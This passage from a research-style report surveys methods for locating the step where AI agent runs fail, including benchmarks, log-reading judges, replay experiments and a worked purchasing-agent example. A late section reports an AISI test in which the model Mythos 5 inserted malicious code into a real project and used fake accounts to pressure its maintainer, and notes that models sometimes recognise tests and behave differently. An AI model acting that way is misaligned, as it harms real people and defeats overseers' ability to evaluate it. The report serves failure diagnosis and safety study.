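| Point where failure becomes inevitable | 96 | The money leaves the company's account |

Someone training a better agent would want to know about step 12, since even a repaired mistake is worth avoiding. Someone trying to prevent another overpayment like this one needs to know about step 31. An alarm could not have detected anything before step 74, and a rule blocking the payment would have had to act by step 96.

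The loss became inevitable at step 96 if "inevitable" means that nobody could still prevent it. If the word only means "past saving" in Zhao and colleagues' sense, it was probably step 74, because every later action on the invoice carried the error forward.

*LongRCA Bench* defines the root cause as the earliest decisive error that was not repaired, and adds rules for teams of agents. If an agent faithfully carries out another agent's wrong instruction, the root cause is the instruction, but if it departs from a sound instruction, the root cause is its own step. A checker that overlooks an existing error is never the root cause. For example, if a planning agent had wrongly told a paying agent that gloves cost 30 dollars a pair, the root cause would be the planner's message, even if the paying agent had checked it carelessly.

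Barke and colleagues look for the first failure from which the agent does not recover. The choice of rule matters because a run usually has several failures to choose from. They marked 295 failures in 44 runs by one multi-agent system, nearly seven per run. All 44 runs came from Who&When, whose annotators sometimes chose a different step than Barke and colleagues did. In one run, the annotators blamed a step from which the system later recovered by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one. Barke and colleagues blame a later step, where an agent made up a file path.

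Other researchers define the decisive step by what would have happened without it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, write τ for the failed run and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ for the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step *t*. With *Z* equal to 1 for a failure and 0 for a success,

decisive step = min { *t* : *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

Under this definition, the step to find is the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run. No step meets the definition when a run contains two independent errors, each enough to make it fail. If the purchasing agent had also overpaid a second supplier for an unrelated reason, correcting step 31 alone would not have saved the run. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by defining the target as the smallest set of steps whose correction would be enough, although in practice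 it mostly looks for one step.

A real run from *LongRCA Bench* shows how much these definitions can differ. A team of agents had to plan a three-day trip to Fort Lauderdale for no more than 1,200 dollars. The accommodation agent mistook nightly prices for two-night totals, so the apartment it chose appeared to cost 317 dollars instead of 634. With 596 dollars of flights, the trip came to 1,230 dollars before food. A checking agent approved the budget, and a manager later corrected a separate 100-dollar arithmetic error but did not correct the lodging price.

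The official answer is step 73, the first of five consecutive steps in which the agent recorded apartment prices. But step 73 concerns an apartment that the team never booked. At step 74, the agent recorded the one the team did book, so correcting step 73 alone might have changed nothing. The search results also didn't specify whether the prices were per night, so the agent made an unsupported assumption but did not misread anything. The price may not even have caused the official failure, because the test's checker rejected the plan on commonsense grounds and never tested the budget.

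### Reading the log directly

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced automated failure attribution along with the Who&When collection, which covers 127 multi-agent systems. They tried three ways of using a language model:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step:** the model goes through the log in order, judging each step as it comes.
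- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on until one step is left.

Their best results were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Wang and colleagues later compared the three on the collection's two parts. In one part, an algorithm had designed the teams and no run is longer than ten steps. In the other, people had designed the system and the runs are longer. With the correct answer to the task available, the methods found the right step this often:

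| Method | Short runs | Longer runs | Tokens per longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% | 0 |
| All at once | 13.5% | 5.2% | 21,581 |
| Step by step | 27.4% | 6.6% | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 24.0% | 6.9% | 34,659 |

Each method has a weakness. A model that reads the whole log at once has to find one sentence in a long text. A model that reads step by step can't tell whether the agent will repair an error later, and it may have to reread the earlier steps each time. Binary search needs only about seven decisions for a run of 120 steps, but all of them must be right. If each had an 80% chance of being right, the search would end on the correct step only 0.8⁷ ≈ 21% of the time. The first decision is also one of the hardest, because the half of the log that contains the error may look fine while the damage appears in the other half.

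These figures are now largely outdated. *LongRCA Bench* repeated the test with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and all three methods found the right step in at least 30.4% of the Who&When runs, more than twice the best result of 2025.

### Tracing an error back to its source

A model that reads a log tends to flag the step where something looks wrong, but that step is often the result of an earlier error. Dependency tracing is meant to correct for this by identifying which earlier steps each step relied on.

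CHIEF, a method from Wang and colleagues, uses a language model to divide the run into subtasks and map how information passed between steps. The model also describes a correct result for each subtask. CHIEF then works backwards from the end of the run, comparing each subtask with its description before narrowing the search to an agent and a step. When a step is wrong, the model checks whether the step's input was already wrong. If so, it traces the information back to where it first became wrong. Finally, CHIEF discards any error that the agents later repaired.

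FALAT, a method from Rafi and colleagues, first has a model describe how the task should go, using the instructions, the tools and the wrong final answer but not the steps in between. Withholding those steps is meant to keep the model from adopting the agent's false assumptions. The model then labels whether a later suspicious step merely builds on an earlier one, introduces a new error, corrects an old one, or is unrelated. FALAT keeps up to three candidate steps and has the model judge whether correcting each one would have produced the right outcome. It also compares the chosen step with the two steps on either side.

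In the purchasing run, the payment at step 96 follows from the approval at step 74, so both methods should drop it. Step 74 is harder because it mixes an inherited error with a new one, so FALAT could label the link either way. Labeling it correctly requires recognizing that the expected total of $6,000 came from the note at step 31.

On Who&When, Rafi and colleagues report that FALAT found the right step in 46.0% of the short runs and 29.1% of the longer ones, well ahead of CHIEF. In their test, CHIEF found the right step in only 10.3% of the longer runs when it used DeepSeek V3.2. Using a version of the same model, Wang and colleagues report that CHIEF found it in 45.6% of the short runs and 29.3% of the longer ones without access to the correct answers, almost identical to FALAT's results. Different settings may explain some of the gap between the two sets of CHIEF results, but FALAT has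 a clear lead only over CHIEF as Rafi and colleagues ran it.

Both methods also assume that a failure comes from one step or a few. Wang and colleagues say it is unclear whether CHIEF works when a series of small deviations causes the failure, and Rafi and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. This assumption excludes many of the failures described earlier, since Rahman and colleagues found no single decisive mistake in 43% of their failed runs.

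Newer work keeps the same basic idea. *DeFA* (October 2026) reports the best step accuracy of the methods it compared on 300 runs from Who&When Pro, with each of three models. Accuracy fell when its developers removed the information about how errors spread but left the candidates unchanged, which is good evidence that this information helps. However, researchers created the failures in Who&When Pro by planting errors, and its runs average only 7.5 steps. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) sets a harder task, finding every annotated error and the connections between them. Its best system found 23.4% of the planning errors with Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% with GPT-5.5.

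### Checking each step against rules

AgentRx, by Barke and colleagues, first uses a language model to turn the agent's obligations into rules. Some rules come from the tool descriptions and the company's policy and apply to the whole run. The model writes others as it works through the run, based on the task and the earlier steps. Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a test that the step must pass. Ordinary code runs the test where it can, and a language model judges the rest. AgentRx logs every violation with the evidence for it, and a model then picks the first step whose violation is enough to explain the failure.

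In one of their examples, a shop assistant looks up a product and tells the customer that there are 11 T-shirt options. The rule recounts the options in the tool's reply, and the count doesn't match. For the purchasing agent, two useful rules would be:

| When the rule applies | What it tests | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent records a price | The unit in the note matches the unit in the price list | Step 31 |
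| The agent approves an invoice | The approved amount equals the invoice total | Step 74 |

The result depends on which rules the model writes. If it wrote only the second rule, which is more obvious, AgentRx would probably identify step 74 as the step where the run went wrong.

Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx improved step accuracy by an average of 75% relative to earlier methods, which can still leave many wrong answers. The list of violations may be more useful to an investigation than the final verdict. A supplier who doubts the company's explanation can compare the note at step 31 with the price list without trusting the model that flagged it. The method also suits a common error, misreading a tool's output, which happened at step 31. That error was the critical failure in 20.5% to 34.1% of the runs, depending on the setting.

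### Comparing the run with healthy ones

A company with thousands of successful runs can look for the step where a failed run departs from the usual pattern. *Error Trace Regression* gives each step an anomaly score based on a reference set of healthy runs, then uses that score and the step's position to estimate how likely the run is to fail. Across three sets of tasks, it reached a sensitivity of 0.81 for the root-cause step, compared with 0.47 for a method based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Sensitivity is the share of true root causes that a method flags. Flagging more steps can raise it, so the 0.81 is not comparable with the accuracy of a method that must name one step.

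A step can look unusual without having caused the failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), which also learns from successful runs, gives an example in which a later, more serious error scored higher than the first one. The same would probably happen with the gloves. Most supplies come singly, so a note giving a price "per unit" looks like hundreds of correct notes, while an approval at ten times the invoice total would stand out.

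*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that reference runs can go out of date as the agent and its tasks change, and that someone has to verify that they were successful. If a company used runs containing overpayments it had never noticed, the method would treat overpaying as normal.

### Small models trained to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, to judge every step of a run. Their human labels marked whether each step was right but not why, so they gave the labels to a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote explanations that matched them. Scout first learned to imitate these explanations for 1,904 runs. It then wrote its own analyses and was rewarded for accurate ones.

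The reward had to deal with the fact that most steps are correct. Let *R*c be the share of correct steps that Scout recognises and *R*i the share of incorrect steps that it catches. If the reward were the average of the two, Scout could score 0.5 by calling every step correct. Rahman and colleagues multiply them instead, so on a failed run the reward is

*r* = 0.7 × *R*c × *R*i + 0.3 × *v*

where *v* is 1 if Scout correctly judges that the run contains a mistake. Calling every step correct now earns nothing, and calling every step wrong earns only the 0.3.

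On 258 runs held back from training, Scout located the first mistake more accurately than much larger models. It could also locate mistakes in biological data analysis, a field absent from its training. Its training labels came from the same annotation project as the test labels, which probably helped, because Scout could learn how these annotators decided borderline cases.

Scout is the small model mentioned earlier that raised success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 90.2% by choosing the best of several attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing from the same attempts, reached 84.3%. Scout's gains were smaller on other tasks, from 75.6% to 78.0% on repairs to real software and from 50.1% to 53.2% on biological data. These results show that Scout can recognise a good run, but they are weaker evidence that it can find the wrong step in a bad one, because choosing a run only requires an overall score.

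In *StepFinder*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a still simpler system that generates no text. It converts each step and the name of the agent that took it into numbers, and a small network scores every step using the ones before and after it. It takes 0.61 seconds for a short Who&When run, versus 2.92 seconds for the fastest method based on a language model. Its step accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than the next best method's on the short runs and 10.4 points higher on the longer ones. A system like this could screen a large archive quickly, but it doesn't give reasons for its scores, so a person would still have to explain the failure.

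### How well the methods do on long runs

The runs in Who&When are short, with a median of 10 steps. *LongRCA Bench* is a more realistic test. Its 1,140 failed runs have a median of 145 steps and cover software repair, terminal work, travel planning, online services and websites. In half of the runs, at least 48 steps follow the root cause. The failures arose naturally, and people labelled every run.

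The same team proposed Root-Cause Trajectory Attribution (RCTA), which works in two stages. A language model first summarises the log in segments and flags suspicious steps. RCTA then retrieves the original text of up to 80 of those steps, so that the final judgement doesn't rest on summaries. For each step, it also retrieves the latest instruction that the agent taking the step had received from another agent. The model compares the instruction with the action to decide whether the agent inherited the error or introduced it.

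The table shows the six methods' results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It includes ECHO, which combines summaries at several levels of detail with a vote across several model-written analyses.

| Method | Right role | Right step | Within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 26.2% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| Step by step | 22.2% | 5.3% | 16.9% |
| Binary search | 23.0% | 3.4% | 13.3% |
| ECHO | 27.5% | 13.2% | 24.7% |
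| FALAT | 19.0% | 2.8% | 12.5% |
| RCTA | 51.1% | 24.1% | 37.4% |

RCTA is clearly the best of the six methods, though it still misses the faulty step three times out of four. It correctly identifies the responsible role, such as the planner or the web browser, 51.1% of the time. That is only 10.8 points better than always guessing the role most often to blame in each group of tasks, which would be right 40.3% of the time. This guess beats the other five methods and equals RCTA on the online services.

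FALAT came last here despite its good results on Who&When. Rafi and colleagues had warned that it may miss connections between distant steps because it processes the log in separate windows. Long logs are a problem for other methods too. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that accuracy tends to fall as the log gets longer, and suggested that irrelevant material hides the evidence. In *LongRCA Bench*, reading the whole log at once found the right step in 21.4% of runs with up to 63 steps, but in only 1.9% of those with more than 220. RCTA's accuracy fell from 34.8% to 23.6%. The longer runs also involve different tasks, so length may not be the only reason for these drops.

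Finding the right passage is difficult, and so is identifying the root cause from it. In a smaller test on 200 runs, the excerpts that RCTA retrieved included the true root cause in 63% of runs, but it gave the right answer in only 28%. When the excerpts included the root cause, the model still chose another step or gave no usable answer more than half the time.

On the same 200 runs, stronger models improved reading all at once more than they improved RCTA. Reading all at once rose from 7.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 17.0% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while RCTA rose from 27.0% to 30.0%. RCTA's best result was 31.5%, with Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol is no longer OpenAI's newest model, so these numbers have probably risen since. In 56 of the 200 runs, none of the 24 combinations of six methods and four models found the official answer.

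Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models on shorter runs, asking for the first mistake. The results include:

| Judge | Software repair | Terminal tasks | Software, within three steps | Terminal, within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 45.8% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 48.7% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 17.3% | 41.9% |

The six models scored at most 26.8% on software repair and 32.3% on terminal tasks at naming the exact step where a run went wrong. All six did better on biological data, where GPT-5.5 reached 63.2%, but that data had only 38 failed runs, averaging fewer than 12 steps each.

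The judge models weren't told that these runs had failed, and they could answer that there was no mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 scored low on software largely because it reported a mistake in only 31.7% of the failed runs. Among the runs it did flag, it identified the right step about 23% of the time, not far behind GPT-5.5's 27%. An investigator usually knows that the run failed and can tell the model, which might produce better results.

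### Do people agree on the step?

All these scores measure agreement with a human label, so they are only as good as the labels. The evidence on human agreement looks contradictory at first. In the data of Rahman and colleagues, two annotators agreed on the location of the first mistake with a kappa of 0.73, which is substantial. *LongRCA Bench* compared 310 pairs of labels for the same runs and found:

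| Comparison | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same role | 66.1% |
| Same step | 40.3% |
| Steps no more than five apart | 50.3% |
| Steps more than 20 apart | 38.1% |

Part of the difference comes from the material. The *LongRCA Bench* runs are several times as long as Rahman and colleagues' runs, and the benchmark's annotators had to judge which errors mattered and which the agents had repaired. More than half of Rahman and colleagues' runs contain no mistake, and if their kappa includes agreement on those runs, it overstates how well people agree about failed runs.

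The annotators' independence may matter more. Rahman and colleagues' labelling tool showed suggestions from a language model, at least for the biological runs, with instructions not to rely on them. Zhao and colleagues report kappas of 0.78 to 0.94, but their annotators started from a draft that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two people who start from the same suggestion will agree more often, whether or not it is right. The annotators for *LongRCA Bench* had model-written summaries of the run but no suggestions about the cause, so their 40.3% agreement is probably a better guide to how often two independent investigators would agree on a long run. These annotators were computer science students, and experienced specialists might agree more.

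When two annotators chose different steps, their choices were within five steps of each other only 17% of the time. Annotators who blamed the same role chose the same step 59.0% of the time, compared with 3.8% for those who blamed different roles. The annotators who disagreed apparently had different explanations for why the run had failed.

Two experts settled the disagreements, and the team dropped 60 of 1,200 runs because of unresolved ambiguity or poor labels. Each remaining run has one official answer, but other answers may still be reasonable.

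Because people disagree about the labels, 100% is too high a standard for judging the 24.1%. On the runs with several human labels, RCTA matched a randomly chosen label 23.5% of the time, while two human labels matched in 40.3% of pairs. RCTA therefore agrees with a person a little more than half as often as another person does. Some of the 56 runs that no combination got right may have debatable answers.

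### Blaming a single step

A method that is right a quarter or a third of the time can't support a finding by itself. Its answers can also change between runs, so an investigator who runs it again may get a different step. *LongRCA Bench* ran RCTA three times on 30 logs, and any two runs named the same step in only 50% to 57% of cases.

The tools are more useful for deciding where to read first. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, the best judges came within three steps of the first mistake in about half the runs. In the purchasing run, the step a judge picked and the three on either side would make up 7 of the 120 steps. Using several methods also helps, because they find different root causes. With each of the four models, RCTA found 23 to 35 that the five other methods missed, and those methods found 27 to 40 that RCTA missed. The outputs don't show which method is right, so a person has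 to read the candidates.

The choice of definition can also affect who looks responsible. Choosing step 31 puts the focus on the developer, whose model misread a price. Choosing step 74 also raises the question of why the vendor's scaffold let an invoice through when the totals disagreed. Choosing step 96 puts the focus on the company, which allowed payments without approval. The developer, vendor and company each have a reason to prefer a definition that implicates someone else, so the investigator should choose one before reading the log. Two people should then label the run separately, and the report should include their disagreements.

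For the purchasing run, a defensible finding would name more than one step. The agent introduced the error at step 31, missed a clear chance to catch it at step 74, and made it expensive at step 96. The log supports all three statements, but it can't show whether a correct note at step 31 would have prevented the overpayment. The only way to find out is to rerun the agent from that point.

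## Testing the explanation by rerunning the agent

An explanation based on a transcript is only a hypothesis, however well it fits. The wrong note at step 31 of the purchasing run may have caused the overpayment. But the order gives the quantity in pairs, so the agent might have multiplied 200 by 30 dollars even if its note had said "per box". Both explanations fit the transcript, but they predict different results if someone corrects the note and reruns the agent.

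*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reading agents' histories isn't enough to distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. One example comes from ActBench, a safety test in which attackers try to make agents act unsafely. Replies from online services carried the attack in 84.9% of 9,199 successful cases, but 84.6% of the tasks the paper examined delivered the attack that way. The high share therefore mostly reflects how the designers built the test, rather than any unusual danger in such replies.

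### The procedure

A replay test has four steps:

1. Restore everything to how it stood just before the suspected step, including the agent's context, its files and the accounts it can see.
2. Put the recorded action back and let the agent continue from there, many times.
3. Do the same with one change, here a note that reads "30 dollars per box".
4. Compare how often the two groups fail.

A simulated bank has to stand in for the real one, or the replays would send the supplier more money.

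The unchanged replays are needed because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt without help. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a collection of failed runs in which rerunning the agent unchanged repaired 6.9% of the failures. The paper calls the unchanged replay a placebo, after the dummy pill in a drug trial.

Suppose the company makes 20 replays of each kind and counts a replay as failed if the agent overpays for the gloves:

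| Note at step 31 | Failed | Succeeded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "30 dollars per unit" (unchanged) | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| "30 dollars per box" (corrected) | 6 | 14 | 30% |

The difference is 60 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 20 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 20) ≈ 0.122

and the 95% interval is 0.60 ± 1.96 × 0.122, or roughly 36 to 84 points. This formula is crude for such small groups. Newcombe's method, which suits them better, gives about 30 to 77. Either way, the note made a large difference. With the same failure rates but only five replays in each group, the simple formula would give an interval from 12 points to more than 100, which is impossible and a sign of too little data.

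The original run can't be repeated with the same random choices, so nobody can be certain that a correct note would have prevented the failure. But the replay counts set a lower limit on the probability that it would have. Out of 100 replays with the wrong note, about 90 would fail, and at most 30 of those would also have failed with the correct note. The correction would therefore have prevented at least 60 of the 90 failures, or two thirds, before allowing for sampling error.

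The exceptions are also worth reading. If the agent still multiplied 200 by 30 in the six runs that failed after the correction, the company needs to fix how the agent handles units as well as how it takes notes. In the two runs that succeeded with the wrong note, the agent may have checked the price list when the totals disagreed at step 74.

The change should contain only what the investigator wants to test. Adding the note "the company owes 600 dollars" would probably make nearly every replay succeed, but it would give the agent the answer. Canale and Soulis guard against this by allowing only one replacement action and removing most of its free text, so that the model proposing the correction can't pass instructions to the agent.

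These replays all start with a given note, so they don't measure how often the agent writes a wrong one. To measure that, the investigator would have the agent repeat step 31 many times. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) automates this kind of test by resampling a step and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts, though Shah validated it only on artificial examples. If the agent wrote "per unit" in 15 of 20 attempts, the company could reword the price list and see whether the number fell.

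### Restoring the same situation

Restoring a run takes more than copying its files. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state five times, and the five copies of each state always behaved alike. But the copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the random number generator's position in its sequence. When the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original.

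An investigator who had only compared the copies with one another would have missed the problem. None of the differences changed the final result, and the experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, so it doesn't show how often such faults mislead a real investigation. An exact repeat may be impossible for models that run on a developer's servers. In that case, the investigator has to check that unchanged replays behave like the original on average.

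The company also has to correct every trace of the error. If it corrects the note in the agent's context but not in the notes file, the agent may open the file later and find "per unit" again. The replay would then test a contradictory situation that never arose in the real run.

### Replays that label and score diagnoses

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used replay to produce training data for a model that locates mistakes. For each failed run, another language model receives the transcript, the error messages and the correct answer. It goes through the steps in order, proposes a small correction to each, and reruns everything that follows. The first correction that turns failure into success marks the decisive error.

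AgenTracer also uses fault injection, which starts with a successful run, corrupts a randomly chosen step and reruns the rest. If the run now fails, AgenTracer labels the corrupted step as the cause. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled runs from six multi-agent systems. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these runs beat the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 18% on Who&When, and its feedback improved existing systems by 4.8% to 14.2%.

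The weakness is that AgenTracer replays each correction once and has no unchanged replays for comparison. Suppose every replay of the purchasing run had a 10% chance of succeeding whatever the correction. The probability that at least one of the 30 steps before step 31 would get the blame by luck is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

Labels from injected faults have a similar problem, because a run that succeeded once might have failed on the second attempt even without the fault. These labels may still be good enough to train a model, which can tolerate some errors, but a single replay is poor evidence about a particular incident.

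Canale and Soulis's ReplayRCA test adds the missing control. It uses a simulated back office that handles refunds, recalls and stock. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step and checks that every earlier observation matches the original run byte for byte. The agent then continues five times with the replacement and, as the control, five times with its original action. The score is the difference in success rates. Across 62 failures, averaging 66 steps, the best of 13 models proposed replacements that raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. The differences between the models were too uncertain to rank them, and there were five failures that no model repaired.

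However, a repair can succeed at a step that didn't cause the failure. Replacing the payment at step 96 with another look at the price list might save the purchasing run, even though the error began at step 31. Canale and Soulis accept this and say their score measures effective intervention, which is narrower than finding the root cause.

### Testing one cause across many runs

A company that sees the same failure repeatedly may care more about its general cause than about any single run. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a cause in simulated security exercises. In the main exercise, the agent had to find a value, complete 2, 8 or 20 further actions, and then use the value. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved all 15 runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved only 5. Flash's failures looked like failures of memory.

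Checkpoints recorded when the agent had seen particular pieces of information. They showed that in nine of its ten failures, Flash had never seen the value it was supposed to remember, so it could not have forgotten it. It found the value in only six runs and solved five of those. The transcripts suggested that it was confusing the protocols that different services used.

To test this, Shao and colleagues generated 92 new versions of the task and ran each in three conditions. The agent received a "rescue" message explaining which protocols the services used, an uninformative placebo message of the same length, or no message. The messages arrived after the agent's second completed command. Before examining the outcomes, the researchers settled how they would analyze them, including a rule for excluding crashed runs that they had added to the original plan. They then repeated the experiment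 with a newer model.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Found the value, rescue message | 83 of 87 (95%) | 72 of 91 (79%) |
| Found the value, placebo message | 57 of 87 (66%) | 90 of 91 (99%) |
| Solved the task after finding the value, all conditions | 205 of 210 (98%) | 90 of 249 (36%) |

Because each version of the task appears in both conditions, the comparison can ignore versions where the message made no difference. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 32 pairs differed, 29 in favour of the rescue message and 3 in favour of the placebo. If the messages were equally useful, each pair would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the probability of so uneven a split would be

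2 × (1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960) / 2³² ≈ 0.000003

where the numbers in brackets count the ways that 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the 32 pairs could favour one side. This is McNemar's test. Five placebo runs had crashed, but the conclusion holds whether they count as successes or failures.

The same message made Gemini 3.7 Flash perform worse. The model found the value nearly every time with the placebo but less often with the help, and most of its failures came after it had found the value. The study doesn't establish why. A diagnosis can stop being true when the model changes, so the company would have to test its explanation again if the purchasing agent's vendor switched models.

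The results of this experiment show that confusion about protocols was a common cause of failure for Gemini 2.5 Flash on this task. Because every run started from the beginning, they can't show that this confusion caused any particular failed run.

### Replaying AISI's security incident

In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Its task was confined to a simulated network, but AISI had left internet access on. AISI reports that the attack caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

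Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so one explanation for the attack was that it had mistaken a real maintainer for a character in the exercise. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces a study of that explanation, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

On long runs, the scaffold replaces older material with a summary so that the model has room to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and added clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They tested nine levels, from no clarifications to 16, and ran 25 continuations of up to 50 turns at each level. Another model made up the tool outputs so that nothing reached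 the internet. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

The clarifications changed the model's answers. With about four of them, Mythos 5 usually stated that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate stayed the same. With all 16, it continued the attack in every run. An explicit instruction did reduce the attacks. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

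If the mistaken identity had been the main cause, correcting it should have reduced the attacks. Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 runs, so the true share of runs in which it would have stopped is unlikely to be above about 11%. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it carry on with the task. They also found 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training favoured finishing tasks, but acknowledge that their evidence is indirect.

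The experiment had no unchanged replay, because the researchers had removed misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" from every version of the summary, including the one with no clarifications. The effect of those words is therefore unknown. The summary also described an attack already under way, and the same facts might have had more effect before the model had settled on its plan.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in conditions where they said that attacking would cause harm, while Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and behaviour was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and slight or absent in the rest.

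### When several errors would each have been enough

Changing one step at a time can miss a cause. Suppose the purchasing agent had also recorded the order at step 40 as 200 boxes of gloves instead of 200 pairs. Correcting only the price gives 200 boxes at 30 dollars a box, which is 6,000 dollars. Correcting only the quantity gives 200 pairs at 30 dollars a pair, which is also 6,000 dollars. The replay would fail with either correction alone, so an investigator might clear both steps.

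Philosophers call this overdetermination. Under the simplest counterfactual test, an event is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Neither error passes this test, because the other would still have led to an overpayment. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005) gives a broader definition in which, roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome would depend on it under some suitable change to the other circumstances. If the agent had recorded the quantity correctly, the overpayment would have depended on the price note, so the price note is a cause. The quantity error is a cause for the same reason. The full definition restricts which changes count, since otherwise almost anything could qualify.

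Chockler and Halpern turned this into a measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). If *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on an event, the event's degree of responsibility is

1 / (*k* + 1)

Each of the two errors becomes decisive only after one other change, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. In a well-known example, a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1.

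These numbers are not shares of a total. Suppose that, in the original purchasing run, either a correct note at step 31 or a proper check at step 74 would have prevented the overpayment on its own. Both steps then have a responsibility of 1. The measure assigns responsibility to events, so someone still has to decide which company or person answers for each one. It also treats outcomes as certain, whereas changing a step in a replay usually only makes the failure more or less likely.

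*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding the smallest sets of corrections that make a failed run succeed. In the example with two wrong entries, the only such set is steps 31 and 40 together. In the original run, there would be two sets, step 31 alone and step 74 alone. On 90 artificial cases, the method found every correct set with an average of 25.3 replays, compared with 56.3 for trying every single step and pair. Testing only one correction at a time missed every case that needed two.

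Their method needs fewer replays because it uses a map of which messages influenced which others. When they hid a tenth of the links, the method found the complete answer in only about 55% of cases. It considers only pairs of errors by different agents, so it would not have tested steps 31 and 40 together. It also needs a correct version of each message, which an investigator may not have.

### Limits of replay

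If the developer has withdrawn the exact model version, outsiders can't rerun the agent as it was. A newer model from the same family is a poor substitute, as the reversal between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash shows. An investigator who expects to need replays should run them while the version is available, or ask the developer to preserve access.

Websites and databases may have changed since the original run. For example, a supplier may have updated its online price list. Saved copies solve part of the problem. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) notes that Who&When Pro was built by reusing stored tool replies and checking replayed browser sessions. But after a correction, the agent may open a page it never visited in the original run. Someone then has to simulate the reply, and a wrong guess could change the result.

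**Irreversible effects.** A replay that starts after step 96 can't test how to prevent the payment, because the money has already gone. The company has to restore the state from before the payment and keep the agent from reaching the real bank. If the original agent deleted a file and nobody had a copy, the company may be unable to restore the earlier state.

Each replay from step 31 to the end takes 90 steps, so 40 replays take 3,600 steps, as many as 30 complete runs. Stopping each replay after the glove payment would save about a quarter of those steps. Testing every step and every pair of steps in the purchasing run with 20 replays each would take about 145,000 replays, so the company first has to choose a few candidate steps by reading the transcript, even though this often leads to the wrong step.

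**Agents that recognise a test.** A model may behave differently if it realises the situation is artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay analysis for this reason. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Newer Anthropic models attacked less in those scenarios than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether the models had improved or had recognised the test.

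Comparing two groups in the same simulation reduces this problem, since the agent can be equally likely to treat both as tests, but doesn't eliminate it. If the purchasing agent treated the simulation as a possible test and checked every total twice, it might pay 600 dollars regardless of what was in its note, and the note would appear to have no effect on the overpayment. The unchanged replays would then rarely reproduce the overpayment, which would warn the investigator of a possible problem. The investigator would have to find out whether the simulation was unconvincing or the original failure was rare.

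## An investigation from start to finish: the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026

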